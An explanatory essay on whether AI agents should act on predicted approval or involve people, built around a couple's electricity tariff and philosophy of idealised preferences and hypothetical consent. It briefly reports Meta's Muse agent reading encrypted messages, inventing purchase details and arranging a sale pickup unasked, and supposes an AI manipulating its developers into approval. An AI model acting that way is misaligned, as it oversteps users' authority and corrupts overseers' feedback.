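# Acting on what people would later endorse, or involving them: how an AI system may be guided by human values

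## Two ways for an AI system to act on a person's values

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as reading their email, comparing prices, filling in forms, and signing them up for things. To do this well, it needs some account of what the person wants. It can predict what they would approve of and act on the prediction, or it can involve them in working out and stating what it should aim at. People disagree about which of these makes an action legitimate. Doctors who treat unconscious patients and trustees who manage other people's money faced versions of this disagreement long before AI.

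### The household

Suppose a couple, Ruth and Daniel, own an electric car and pay a flat 25 pence per unit of electricity. Ruth has set up an AI agent with access to the electricity account and the car's charger. A supplier offers a time-varying tariff: 10 pence a unit between midnight and five in the morning, 40 pence between four and seven in the evening, and 25 pence the rest of the day. The car uses 2,500 units a year, so charging it only after midnight would save 2,500 × 15 pence, or £375. The couple also use about 900 units a year in the early evening, mostly for cooking, and these would cost 15 pence more each, or £135 in total. Switching would therefore save them £240 a year, but the car would no longer be full by bedtime.

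Based on a year of bills and messages, the agent predicts that the couple will be glad of the change. It could sign the contract tonight, reset the charger and let them find out from a notification. The agent would then be acting on anticipated endorsement, which is a prediction that a person will or would endorse an action, used as the reason for taking it.

The agent could instead involve them. At minimum, it could send a yes-or-no question to Ruth's phone. To involve them more, it could explain the tariff, ask both of them when they need the car and how much charge they want in reserve, and let them write the rule it follows and rewrite it later. Participatory input is whatever people contribute by taking part in forming, stating or revising the values a system acts on.

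Both courses can end with the same tariff and the same £240, but the agent's reason for signing differs. An agent acting on anticipated endorsement signs because it predicts that Ruth and Daniel would later endorse the decision, whereas one that involves them signs because of something they said or decided.

Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2016) tested two prototypes of roughly this kind of software in people's homes. The prototypes worked out the best tariff for a household and could switch to it. Users could move at any time between suggestions only, semi-autonomy and full autonomy. This kept them engaged despite the software's occasional mistakes, and they tended to take responsibility for bad outcomes themselves. That is some evidence that having a say makes a decision feel more like the user's own, though users' readiness to take the blame also benefits whoever built the software. People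 do seem to want a say at first. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) interviewed 12 UK residents about household energy agents, and all of them initially preferred one that advised them and acted only with explicit permission.

### Four meanings of "what the person wants"

The prediction that Ruth will be glad doesn't specify what would make it true, because "what Ruth wants" can mean at least four things. Suppose the agent goes ahead, so the new tariff is in place and there is no charging before midnight.

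- **What she says now.** When Ruth set up the agent she typed "keep our bills as low as you can". That favours the switch, with no conditions attached.
- **What she would say if the agent asked now.** She would refuse. Daniel's mother is ill and lives forty miles away, and Ruth pictures him at eleven at night with an empty car.
- **What she would want if she were better informed.** Ruth does not know that the charger can bring the battery up to 40% at seven, when the evening peak ends, and leave the rest until midnight. If a fifth of the car's electricity moves to the earlier slot, that costs £75 of the £240. Knowing this, she would take the tariff and reject the full delay.
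- **What she will say afterwards.** By spring there has been no emergency and she has stopped thinking about the charger. She is glad of the money and would keep everything as it is. She is also annoyed that the agent signed a contract in her name, and tells it never to do so again without asking.

So one outcome gets four different answers: an unconditional yes, a no, a yes to half of it, and a yes to the result but a no to how it came about. An agent built to do "what the user wants" has to choose among these answers, unless its designers have already chosen without noticing.

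The agent also learns about each of them differently. Ruth's instruction is on record. The agent can find out what she would say if asked by asking her, which takes a minute of her attention. Nobody can observe what she would want if better informed. The agent can tell her about the 40% reserve and see what she says, but it has to choose which facts to tell her, and there are always more it could add. Such a want is called an idealised preference, meaning what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. (Full-information theories, which identify a person's good with wants of this kind, face the same difficulty.) The agent can observe her verdict in the spring, but only after the contract, which will have partly shaped it. If the agent had left the charger alone, she would never have grown used to midnight charging.

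### Preference, endorsement, participation and legitimacy

A preference is a ranking of one thing over another. Ruth prefers a fully charged car at ten o'clock to an extra pound in the bank, even if she has never thought about it. Endorsement is a person's approval, on consideration, of a preference, an action or the way it came about. Someone who looks at their phone every five minutes evidently prefers looking to not looking, but may not endorse that preference. In the spring, Ruth endorses her tariff but not how she came to have it.

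Ruth participates only if she actually has a conversation about the car, however accurately the agent forecasts what she would have said. If the conversation's only purpose was to find out her view, a good enough forecast could replace it. But if she would have formed her view through the conversation, or had a claim to be part of the decision, even a correct forecast does not fully replace it.

An action is legitimate when whoever took it had the standing to take it, so that the people it affects cannot complain that someone bypassed them, even if they dislike the result. This is separate from whether the action benefits them. The switch would leave the couple £240 better off, but that does not settle whether the agent was entitled to sign. If Ruth authorises the switch and the supplier doubles the night price in March, the couple may lose money, but the agent will still have acted within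 its authority.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes the same point about stealing. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that does not entitle them to steal (except perhaps in very constrained circumstances), so it does not entitle an AI system to steal for them. This example concerns the claims of other people, whereas the tariff example concerns Ruth's claim over her own affairs, but in both the AI system lacks permission to provide a real benefit. The obvious defence of the agent is that Ruth would have agreed. Philosophers have long disputed whether such hypothetical consent, which a person has not given but would give under stated conditions, can justify an action as actual consent does.

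Some of the agent's decisions also affect people other than Ruth. Daniel drives the car too, and he never set up the agent, so Ruth's approval, whether given or predicted, does not obviously cover his night drive to his mother's. A similar problem would arise if a regulator moved every home in a region to the new tariff by default because it forecast that most households would be pleased. Even if the forecast were perfectly accurate, some households would live under a rule they reject, and correctly predicting the majority's view does not justify the rule to them.

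For decisions that bind many people, Gabriel argues, the task is not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Reasonable people would go on disagreeing about it, and a system designed around one doctrine would impose that doctrine on everyone else. He looks instead for fair ways to choose principles and considers three:

- One relies on principles that people of different outlooks already accept for their own different reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate.
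- Another borrows the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls and asks what people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society.
- Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision, supplies the last.

The contrast between predicted and actual approval also applies at this level. The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment, so any agreement reached behind it is hypothetical, whereas a shared commitment to human rights has to be found among actual people.

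### Gabriel's list of targets

In AI research, "alignment" means making an AI system act in accordance with human aims or values. Gabriel complains that researchers use the word for several different goals. He distinguishes six, mostly with one person and one agent in mind.

| The agent aligns with | In the household | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It lowers the bill by any means, switching off the freezer included | Excessive literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
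| Expressed intentions | It lowers the bill in the way Ruth meant | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a very fast system may outrun anyone's directions |
| Revealed preferences | It infers from a year of charging what the couple care about | Behaviour is ambiguous, says little about rare situations, and includes choices that harm people |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | It sets the 40% reserve that Ruth would ask for if she knew of it | Someone has to correct the preferences people actually show, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
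| Interest or well-being | It does whatever leaves the couple best off, all things considered | What is good for someone may not be what they are entitled to |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as Ruth or her society defines that | Which values, and who selects them? |

A prediction of Ruth's approval will usually start from her behaviour, so the problems with revealed preferences apply to it. Gabriel cites the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who observed that any stretch of behaviour would be the best choice under many different goals. The couple plug in their car at six every evening, perhaps because they want it full by ten, or perhaps because that is when they get home and they do not care when it charges. In the second case, the midnight delay would not inconvenience them. Their record also leaves out emergencies, such as a midnight drive to a sick relative,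 because they have not had one yet. Gabriel names emergencies as a case in which revealed preferences fail just when the stakes are high. He adds a worry from the economist Amartya Sen that people who have had few opportunities come to want less. A family that has never been able to afford proper heating will look, from its bills, as if it likes the cold. Preferences shaped by a restricted set of options, often an unjustly restricted one, are usually called adaptive preferences.

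Gabriel favours values, or more exactly principles, as the target. A principle can combine the other targets, for instance by leaving people free to direct their agents as they please within limits that protect everyone else. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the principles.

An agent ordinarily gets instructions and expressed intentions by involving the household. Involvement matters again at the bottom of the table, where the question is who selects the values. An agent that acts on a prediction draws its evidence largely from revealed preferences, and often justifies the action by informed preferences. The argument is that Ruth would say no tonight, but only because she does not know about the reserve. However, the agent in the example predicts that she will be glad afterwards, and later approval is not one of the six targets. It is also an awkward target, because the agent's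 own action can change it.

The list also gives things for the agent to match, with less guidance on how the agent should find out what they are. Someone who chooses informed preferences still has to decide whether the agent should guess what Ruth would prefer if she knew the facts, or go through the facts with her.

### Personal agents in 2026

Millions of people now have an agent that could do something like this. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada set up Meta's agent, Muse, in the six weeks after its release on 8 September 2026. Shopping is its most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives the company a financial interest in Muse predicting that the user would want to buy.

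OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company extended them from its $100-a-month subscribers to those paying $20. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, from July 2025, OpenAI promised that an earlier product would request permission before doing anything of consequence. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* emphasizes helping before the user asks, for example by noticing an increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, although a dot that spots a refund still waits for approval before requesting it.

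According to internal company posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Muse went into users' encrypted personal messages and supplied made-up information about purchases. In September, a man who was using Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace found that it had negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, given out his home address and arranged a pickup. He wanted a buyer, but he had not realised that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

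## Choosing whose approval counts: the present, future or idealised person

Before an agent can predict whether Ruth would approve of the new tariff, someone has to decide which version of her it should consider: the one who would refuse tonight, the one who knows about the 40% reserve, or the one looking back in the spring. Philosophers have worked on much the same problem since the nineteenth century. Many of them wanted to explain what is good for a person in terms of what that person wants, but people often want things that make their lives worse.

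The endorser is the person whose approval the agent is to predict, and whoever specifies the endorser has several choices to make. The endorser could be Ruth alone, or Ruth and Daniel together. Ruth could be answering tonight, in a month or in ten years. She could know what she knows now, what the agent knows, or everything there is to know. She could answer immediately, or after a week's thought and an argument with Daniel.

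Ruth's later preferences may depend on what the agent does, so the agent cannot settle which moment's approval should count by acting and seeing what she says later. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who knows that if they marry they will prefer being unmarried, and that if they stay unmarried they will prefer being married. Similarly, if the couple would miss having a fully charged car on the new tariff and resent the bills on the old one, they would later disapprove of either choice. With electricity, it is probably more common for people to get used to what they have. The couple would then be content with either tariff, and their later approval would not help the agent choose between them.

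### Desires that survive the facts

The usual remedy is to count the approval of an idealised version of the person. John Stuart Mill inspired the idea that the better of two options for someone is the one they would prefer, moral considerations aside, if they were fully acquainted with both (Sobel, 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). Henry Sidgwick asked what a person would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting each thing would be like.

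Richard Brandt turned this into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). It brings the relevant facts to a person's mind, repeatedly and vividly, while a current desire is active, using only facts and no praise, blame or appeals to values. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he considered a desire rational if it would survive the process. Ruth wants a full battery by bedtime. If the wish would fade once she had properly taken in how far the car goes on 40%, it rested on a mistake about range. If it would persist because a full battery lets her sleep, it counts, even if she never needs the miles.

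In Peter Railton's version, from "Facts and Values" (1986), the fully informed person acts as an adviser to their actual self. A person's good is what they would want their actual self to want or pursue if they were fully and vividly informed about their actual situation and made no errors of reasoning. This matters because a fully informed person has different needs. An informed Ruth has no use for a page explaining the tariff, so an agent that copied her wants would never explain anything to the real Ruth. An agent that asked what the informed Ruth would want for the real one would provide the page, because the real Ruth doesn't know what is on it.

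An agent can't take "fully informed" quite literally. Full information would include the night Daniel's mother will ring, and an adviser who knew the date would tell Ruth to fill the car that evening and forget about the reserve. No agent could predict that advice. Brandt limited the facts to those available at the time, and something like his limit is unavoidable in practice. The drawback is that what is good for Ruth then depends on how much people happen to know in the year she is deciding.

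### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies the same kind of idea to humanity as a whole. He is looking for a goal that a superintelligent AI system, far more capable than any person, could safely pursue. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". A helper who knows where the diamond is and hands over box A has followed Fred's request without helping him.

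Fred with one extra fact is so close to the real Fred that nobody notices the idealisation. Now suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a powerful AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and different courses of education would produce Freds who write different programs. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, and at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. (Bykvist's reluctant spouse is muddled in this sense.)

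The volition he has in mind is what people would wish under several improvements at once:

- If they "knew more", as with Fred and the boxes.
- If they "thought faster", so that they found the simpler plan they would have come to after another week.
- If they were "more the people we wished we were". Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. He wants to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people, but really he hates him. With less hatred he would be horrified at the idea, so the killing is no part of his volition.
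- If they "had grown up farther together", because people change one another's minds, and an extrapolation of each person reasoning alone would leave that out.

People's own wishes also determine which of their desires the extrapolation should include, and the procedure may rewrite itself if they would want it to.

Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to describe how the wishes of billions of people combine. Under his proposal, a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%, so it is not a majority vote. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the system should leave the options open. Where the extrapolation is too chaotic to read, the system "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down.

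He began revising the proposal within two days of writing it. He removed the rules about how much agreement an action needs from the starting procedure, and treated them as something the procedure might later choose. The procedure is meant to find out what arrangement people would want, which could be something other than those rules. He also considered why each individual should not get their own extrapolated wish. One reason was that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult, so a system that extrapolated only from what is in it might give the child a future its parents would find appalling.

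Yudkowsky was unsure whether anyone living should check the predicted outcome. He discusses a "Last Judge" who would look at it and answer only yes or no. But an American of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000, including changes that nearly everyone now regards as progress. Giving present people a veto protects against faulty extrapolation, but it also blocks moral improvements they cannot yet recognise.

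Yudkowsky sets a much tighter limit for people helping other people. A human helper should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because our predictions are unreliable and our urge to interfere for someone's own good is strong. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but a household agent in 2026 is more like the human helper. It predicts imperfectly, and its maker may earn a fee on what it buys. The 40% reserve would fall within the tighter limit because Ruth would agree once she heard about it, but a plan she would accept only after a course in energy economics would not.

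A user such as Ruth can also apply this idea to herself alone, by instructing an agent to do what she would have wanted if she had thought carefully. A language model trained only to continue text would respond with whatever tends to follow such instructions in its training data, which may not resemble anything Ruth would conclude. A model trained to follow instructions will try to do what she asked, but the instruction leaves it to decide how long Ruth thinks, what she reads and whether Daniel is in the room.

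### Whether one adviser can compare every life

Railton's adviser has to know what each option would be like to live through. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no such adviser is possible when the options are very different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates the problem by comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness. Trying peach ice cream leaves your tastes much as they were, but either of these lives would develop some sensibilities and stifle others, and a normal person would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either one. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

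Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the adviser might acquire the knowledge. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, she cannot experience the first kiss in a later life as someone who has never kissed anybody. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she experiences each one fresh but produces many verdicts from many standpoints, which someone then has to weigh against one another.

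The pseudonymous writer Gwern collects the replies in *Against utilitarianism*. Stephen Campbell proposes that the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa holds that she could know enough about a life without adopting its point of view. Gwern replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard that no way of judging anything meets. Norlin adds that Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything there is to know, but not to one who knows everything she is capable of knowing.

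These replies seem good enough for most of what an agent does. A person can choose between a full battery and a 40% reserve without having lived two lives. The objection is still strong when the choice would change the person making it, for instance if Daniel is wondering whether to give up his job and look after his mother. After five years of looking after her, he would care about things that he can't fully imagine now, and if he stayed at work he would come to care about different things. An agent that reported a single predicted verdict here would be overstating what there is to know.

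Rosati also argued that such an adviser, even if one existed, might be a stranger to the person being advised. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but if she has none herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it. The worry is about non-alienation, the part of autonomy that consists in having a life that fits one's own deep commitments. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based theories to the same intuition, that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person's own ends.

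In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she already has some reason to listen to a kinder version of herself. The argument gives no such reason to someone who is content to be tactless, and perhaps it shouldn't. This suggests that an AI agent should imagine the endorser as better informed but leave what she cares about unchanged, unless she has said that she wants to change it.

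### Facts do not come in one form

Brandt's procedure requires someone to represent the facts vividly, but David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in many ways, with different effects on what a person wants. With the reserve, the new tariff saves the couple £240 − £75 = £165 a year, which is also 45 pence a day. "Daniel may need to stop and charge on the way home" and "Daniel may be standing alone at a public charger at two in the morning" can describe the same event. The second is more vivid, but a designer who chose it for that reason would be favouring caution over money. Even if Ruth were shown every description, someone would still decide how much time to give to each.

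The best defence of Brandt's theory is to count only the desires a person would keep however the facts were fairly presented. Some desires won't pass this test, and the theory could not settle what to do about them. An agent can apply the test fairly directly by predicting Ruth's answer under several descriptions. If her predicted answer changes when the saving is given per day instead of per year, it reflects the wording more than what Ruth wants.

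### What idealising adds

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch objects to improving the endorser at all. His target is subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because that person wants them. Enoch compares a desire to a watch. People change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to change the battery. Informing Ruth likewise makes sense if there is an independent fact about what is good for her. But if her desires are what make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve them. Enoch thinks it isn't enough to reply that people's actual desires give bad results, because a theory needs some reason for its conditions besides the fact that they deliver the answers its supporters wanted.

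Sobel, who had called full-information theories unworkable in 1994, defended subjectivism on this point in 2009. He argued that a desire formed in ignorance is not really for the thing as it is. When Ruth refuses the new tariff, she is refusing an empty car at eleven at night, which the tariff with a reserve doesn't involve. Informing her helps her see the option clearly without assuming that she ought to choose it. Sobel compares this with a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the organisers make people cleanse their palates between flavours and change the order of the samples. They can do this without knowing which flavour should win. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

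Sobel's defence seems sound, but it covers only the conditions that help a person see accurately what an option would be like. Calmness, consistency and empathy need some other justification. A designer who has the agent predict what Ruth would say "after calm reflection" is favouring her calm judgement over her anxious one. There may be a good reason to do so, for instance that Ruth has said she regrets decisions she makes when anxious, but that reason comes from Ruth and depends on someone having asked her.

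### The same facts in two orders

The organisers of a tasting change the order of the samples because order affects what people like. Order can also affect what a household wants. Suppose the couple are choosing between the flat price, with a full car by bedtime, and the new tariff with the 40% reserve, which saves £165. The charger has no setting between 40% and full, and filling the car every evening on the new tariff would leave them £135 a year worse off than they are now. On 40%, the car goes 100 miles in mild weather but only 75 in a hard frost, and the trip to Daniel's mother and back is 80 miles.

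In one version, the agent tells them about the saving first. They talk about what to do with £165 and start to think of it as theirs. A few days later the agent mentions the frost. They now ask whether to give up £165 a year so that Daniel never has to stop on the way home on a freezing night. They would pay only up to £100 for that, so they take the new tariff.

In the other version, the agent starts with the frost. They agree that the car should always be able to get Daniel there and back. Then the agent tells them about the saving, and they consider how much they would want in return for giving up this guarantee. They would want at least £250, so they keep the flat price.

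Both versions of the couple end up knowing the same facts, and both have done their sums correctly. The order in which they learned the facts changes their choice for any saving between £100 and £250. Below £100 they would keep the flat price whichever fact came first, and above £250 they would switch. More information doesn't resolve the disagreement, because neither version lacks any. Asking them whether they decided sensibly doesn't resolve it either, because one version will say it would have been silly to throw away £165 to avoid a short stop, and the other that they nearly gave up their peace of mind for 45 pence a day.

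An agent predicting what the couple would want "if they knew the facts" has to pick a rule for this:

- It could use the order in which they would ordinarily meet the facts. But most people hear about a tariff from an advertisement, which starts with the saving, so the supplier's marketing department would in effect be choosing.
- It could tell the imagined couple that the order affects their answer. They might then settle on one figure for what the guarantee is worth, but nothing determines which.
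- It could act only if both orders lead to the same verdict. The couple then keep the flat price, which costs them £165 a year and favours whatever arrangement they already have.
- It could give the real couple the facts and let them sort it out, in which case it is no longer acting on a prediction.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) thinks that people have no settled method for working out their values that an AI system could simply follow to the end. The values they end up with may depend on which books they read first or whom they happened to meet. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, containing no falsehoods, would turn them into an egoist. Reading it could be seen as becoming better informed or as a kind of brainwashing. After reading it, they would say it had made them better informed, but their saying so would not be evidence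 either way.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right procedure for idealising a person. A designer could pick one without consulting the person, but will then find it hard to justify details such as how much weight to give simple principles relative to strong intuitions. The designer could use the procedure the person favours now, but people are often torn about this too, and can be wrong. Or the designer could use the procedure the person would favour after idealisation, but this is circular. Such approval is also too easy to get, because someone who had been thoroughly brainwashed might well approve of the brainwashing.

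One reply is that different procedures may converge. Another is that they needn't converge completely. Hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would want to spend their life eating bricks, and even that much agreement is useful. Similarly, Yudkowsky did not mind which self-consistent endpoint humanity reached, if there were several, as long as it was a good place to live. This reply is strong when the alternative is a catastrophe, and partial agreement is also enough to settle that a household agent shouldn't switch off the freezer. It helps less with the tariff, because the procedures give different answers about the choice the agent has to make.

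Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers. A person can take into account what these selves would want, but still has to decide whom to listen to. On this view, the agent could tell Ruth what she would probably decide after hearing the facts in each order. She might find that helpful, but neither forecast would be her decision.

### Reflection that people do for themselves

Some people who work on AI alignment have responded by changing the target. They would judge an opinion by how someone arrived at it, and have AI systems aim for what they call legitimate deliberation. The idea starts from the question of when it makes sense to defer to another person's opinion, or to one's own later one. Let P_now(*x*) be the probability Ruth gives today to some claim *x*, such as "the reserve will be enough for us", and P_later(*x*) the probability she will give it in a year. She defers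 to her later self about *x* if, for any range from *a* to *b*,

P_now(*x* | P_later(*x*) is between *a* and *b*) is also between *a* and *b*.

In other words, if she found out what she was going to think, she would think it now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should always treat their future opinions this way. Real people have good reasons not to. Ruth remembers yesterday's lunch better now than she will in a year, and nobody should defer to the opinions they will hold when drunk.

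One advantage of an AI system that deferred to all its later feedback is that it would shut down on Tuesday if its developers were predictably going to conclude that it should have done so. However, it could also manipulate the developers into approving of something and then treat their approval as correct. So it should defer only to feedback that people reached legitimately, for example without deception or pressure. Nobody has a complete account of what "legitimately" covers. The proposal is that AI systems and people would work this out together over time, and that a system with a roughly correct idea of it would help correct the remaining errors.

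It isn't clear that this would happen. People's ideas of legitimacy conflict much as their other values do, and a system that recognised nearly every form of manipulation could still do great harm with the one it missed. The tariff example also shows that opposite verdicts can both look legitimate, since nobody lied to the couple or hurried them in either order.

A stronger view is that skipping a person's reflection removes what would have made its result legitimate. On large questions, a person's considered preference may not exist until they have worked it out, and how they work it out is up to them. An AI system that announced the result early would have to predict the outcome of the process the person would have chosen. If that process were something like living a long life, predicting its outcome might require a simulation so detailed that the simulated person would matter morally too.

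If Ruth wants to reflect in her own time, an AI system that does what she wants will let her. This doesn't remove the conflict, because the system is then acting on what she now wants about the process and has given up predicting where the process leads. The argument is, however, much stronger for questions about how to live than for a contract with an electricity supplier, which the couple could discuss over dinner.

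A more modest position, which still allows a good deal of prediction, is that aligned AI is no substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and what they value. AI may well be part of that process, but people should decide when and how it takes part, rather than leaving the decision to companies rushing to release products before their competitors. In the meantime, AI systems can give people time and safety, and keep their options open.

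### What a specification has to state

The instruction "Act if Ruth would approve" leaves out most of what an agent would need. The table gives one possible fuller version for the household. Other versions would be reasonable, but each would have to fill in every line.

| What to state | One version for the household | If nobody states it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Ruth and Daniel, separately | Ruth's yes stands in for Daniel's |
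| When | This week, before the contract, with neither of them ill or exhausted | The agent can pick whichever later moment suits its plan |
| What they are approving | That the agent signs this contract tonight | Being content with the tariff passes for agreeing to the signature |
| What they know | Hourly prices, the saving, the reserve and the range in frost | The agent imagines them knowing whatever produces a yes |
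| How the facts reach them | In either order, with the saving per year and per day | The order or the wording settles the matter |
| How they reflect | Half an hour's conversation with each other | "On reflection" can mean anything from a minute to a lifetime |
| What stays fixed | Everything they care about now, including a good night's sleep | The agent improves their character as well as their information |
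| What happens if the answers differ | No switch, and the agent brings them the facts | The agent guesses |

On this version, the agent should leave the tariff alone because the answer depends on which fact comes first. Someone could also test the agent's predictions by giving the same facts to a few dozen similar couples, with half the couples hearing them in each order, then letting them talk for half an hour and comparing what they say with what the agent expected. Nobody could run such a test on a prediction of what Ruth would want if she knew everything.

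## Judging what hypothetical or later approval can justify

Suppose the supplier improves its offer, so that the couple would save £300 a year even with the 40% reserve. The agent has correctly predicted that Ruth and Daniel would now take the new tariff whichever fact they heard first, but it hasn't asked them. If it signs tonight, it can appeal to hypothetical consent, because the couple would have agreed if it had explained the offer and asked. It can also appeal to subsequent consent, which a person actually gives after the action, because the couple may agree once they find out. Philosophers have argued about both kinds of consent, mostly as they apply to doctors, parents and governments, and psychiatric researchers have asked patients afterwards what they thought.

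### Two objections to hypothetical consent

In some cases, hypothetical consent seems to make a difference. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) starts with an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for this, and she can't give it. But she would have consented if conscious, and that appears to make the transfusion permissible. In another case, loosely based on one of Mill's, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander who doesn't share his language, and can't wait for an interpreter, holds him back. The man protests, but he would have agreed to this if he had known the bridge was unsafe.

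The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued against Rawls in 1975 that a hypothetical contract isn't even a weak contract, because nobody has made it. The same seems true of hypothetical consent. People can change what others may do to them by consenting, but only if they actually consent.

The other objection is that the person's underlying reasons do all the work. The patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about. Those look like good enough reasons to give her the blood, without any mention of what she would say. Enoch sets this out as the Transitivity Argument:

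1. The action is permissible because the person would consent to it.
2. The person would consent because of certain underlying reasons.
3. "Because" is transitive here: if A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the action is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So the hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the action.

The argument allows hypothetical consent to count as evidence. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do needn't think that Jesus's doing something makes it right. Similarly, the agent's forecast of Ruth's answer could be a good clue to whether the tariff suits her. But people who appeal to hypothetical consent usually want it to help justify the act itself, as actual consent does.

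### Where the Transitivity Argument breaks

Enoch accepts the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He draws an analogy with chemistry. A substance's physical structure makes it soluble in water, but several different structures could do this. If any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does, even though the structure explains the solubility.

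Consent can work in the same way. The patient might agree to the transfusion because she fears death, loves life, obeys doctors blindly, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in every case where she would agree, and only in those cases, the doctor needs to know only that she would agree. Wanting to finish the paper may be why she would agree, but the transfusion is permissible because she would agree. Similarly, a surgeon who has a patient's actual consent doesn't usually have to check whether the patient's reasons for agreeing are good.

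This reply only removes an argument against hypothetical consent, and it works better for some hypothetical conditions than for others. "If she were conscious" and "if he knew about the bridge" leave open which reasons the person would act on. "If he were rational" may not, because whoever imagines the rational version has to decide which reasons a rational person would act on, and those reasons then seem to justify the action directly. Similarly, forecasting what Ruth would say if she knew about the 40% reserve differs from forecasting what she would say if she were sensible about money. An agent that relies on the second forecast relies mostly on its own view of what is sensible.

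Ronald Dworkin's objection needs a different answer. Hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person because it can't do what they want water for. So we should ask what people want actual consent for, and whether hypothetical consent can do any of that.

### Non-alienation and sovereignty

To find out, Enoch compares five patients who need a transfusion. One is the unconscious patient who would have agreed. Two are conscious and refuse: a Christian Scientist because her religion forbids it, and a man because he has a severe fear of needles. The last two have the same religion and the same fear, respectively, but are unconscious and would have refused if awake.

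He thinks doctors may treat the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure whether they may treat the unconscious Christian Scientist, but quite sure that treating her is more troubling. A prediction of what they would say can't explain this difference, since both would refuse. Their later reactions can't fully explain it either. He thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist turned out to be perfectly happy that she had received the blood.

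The two cases differ in how deep the refusal goes. The Christian Scientist endorses her wish to refuse. She wants to have it and act on it, and she thinks of it as part of who she is. The anxious man would like to be rid of his fear. Enoch takes this idea of desires about one's own desires from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Overriding either refusal goes against what the person wants, but overriding hers also violates something close to the centre of her life.

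Enoch tests whether hypothetical consent matters in addition to deep commitments by imagining an unconscious patient who is a devout but weak-willed Christian Scientist. If he were conscious, he would give in and ask for a blood transfusion, so his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts for it. His case seems different both from that of a believer who would hold firm and from that of someone with no religious objection. This is some evidence that both commitments and hypothetical consent matter, though it rests on intuitions about a rather unusual patient.

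These cases concern non-alienation, the fit between a person's life and their deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can support non-alienation if the imagined conditions bring out what the person identifies with and exclude what they would rather be rid of. For example, a doctor can respect an unconscious patient's commitments even though the patient cannot express them.

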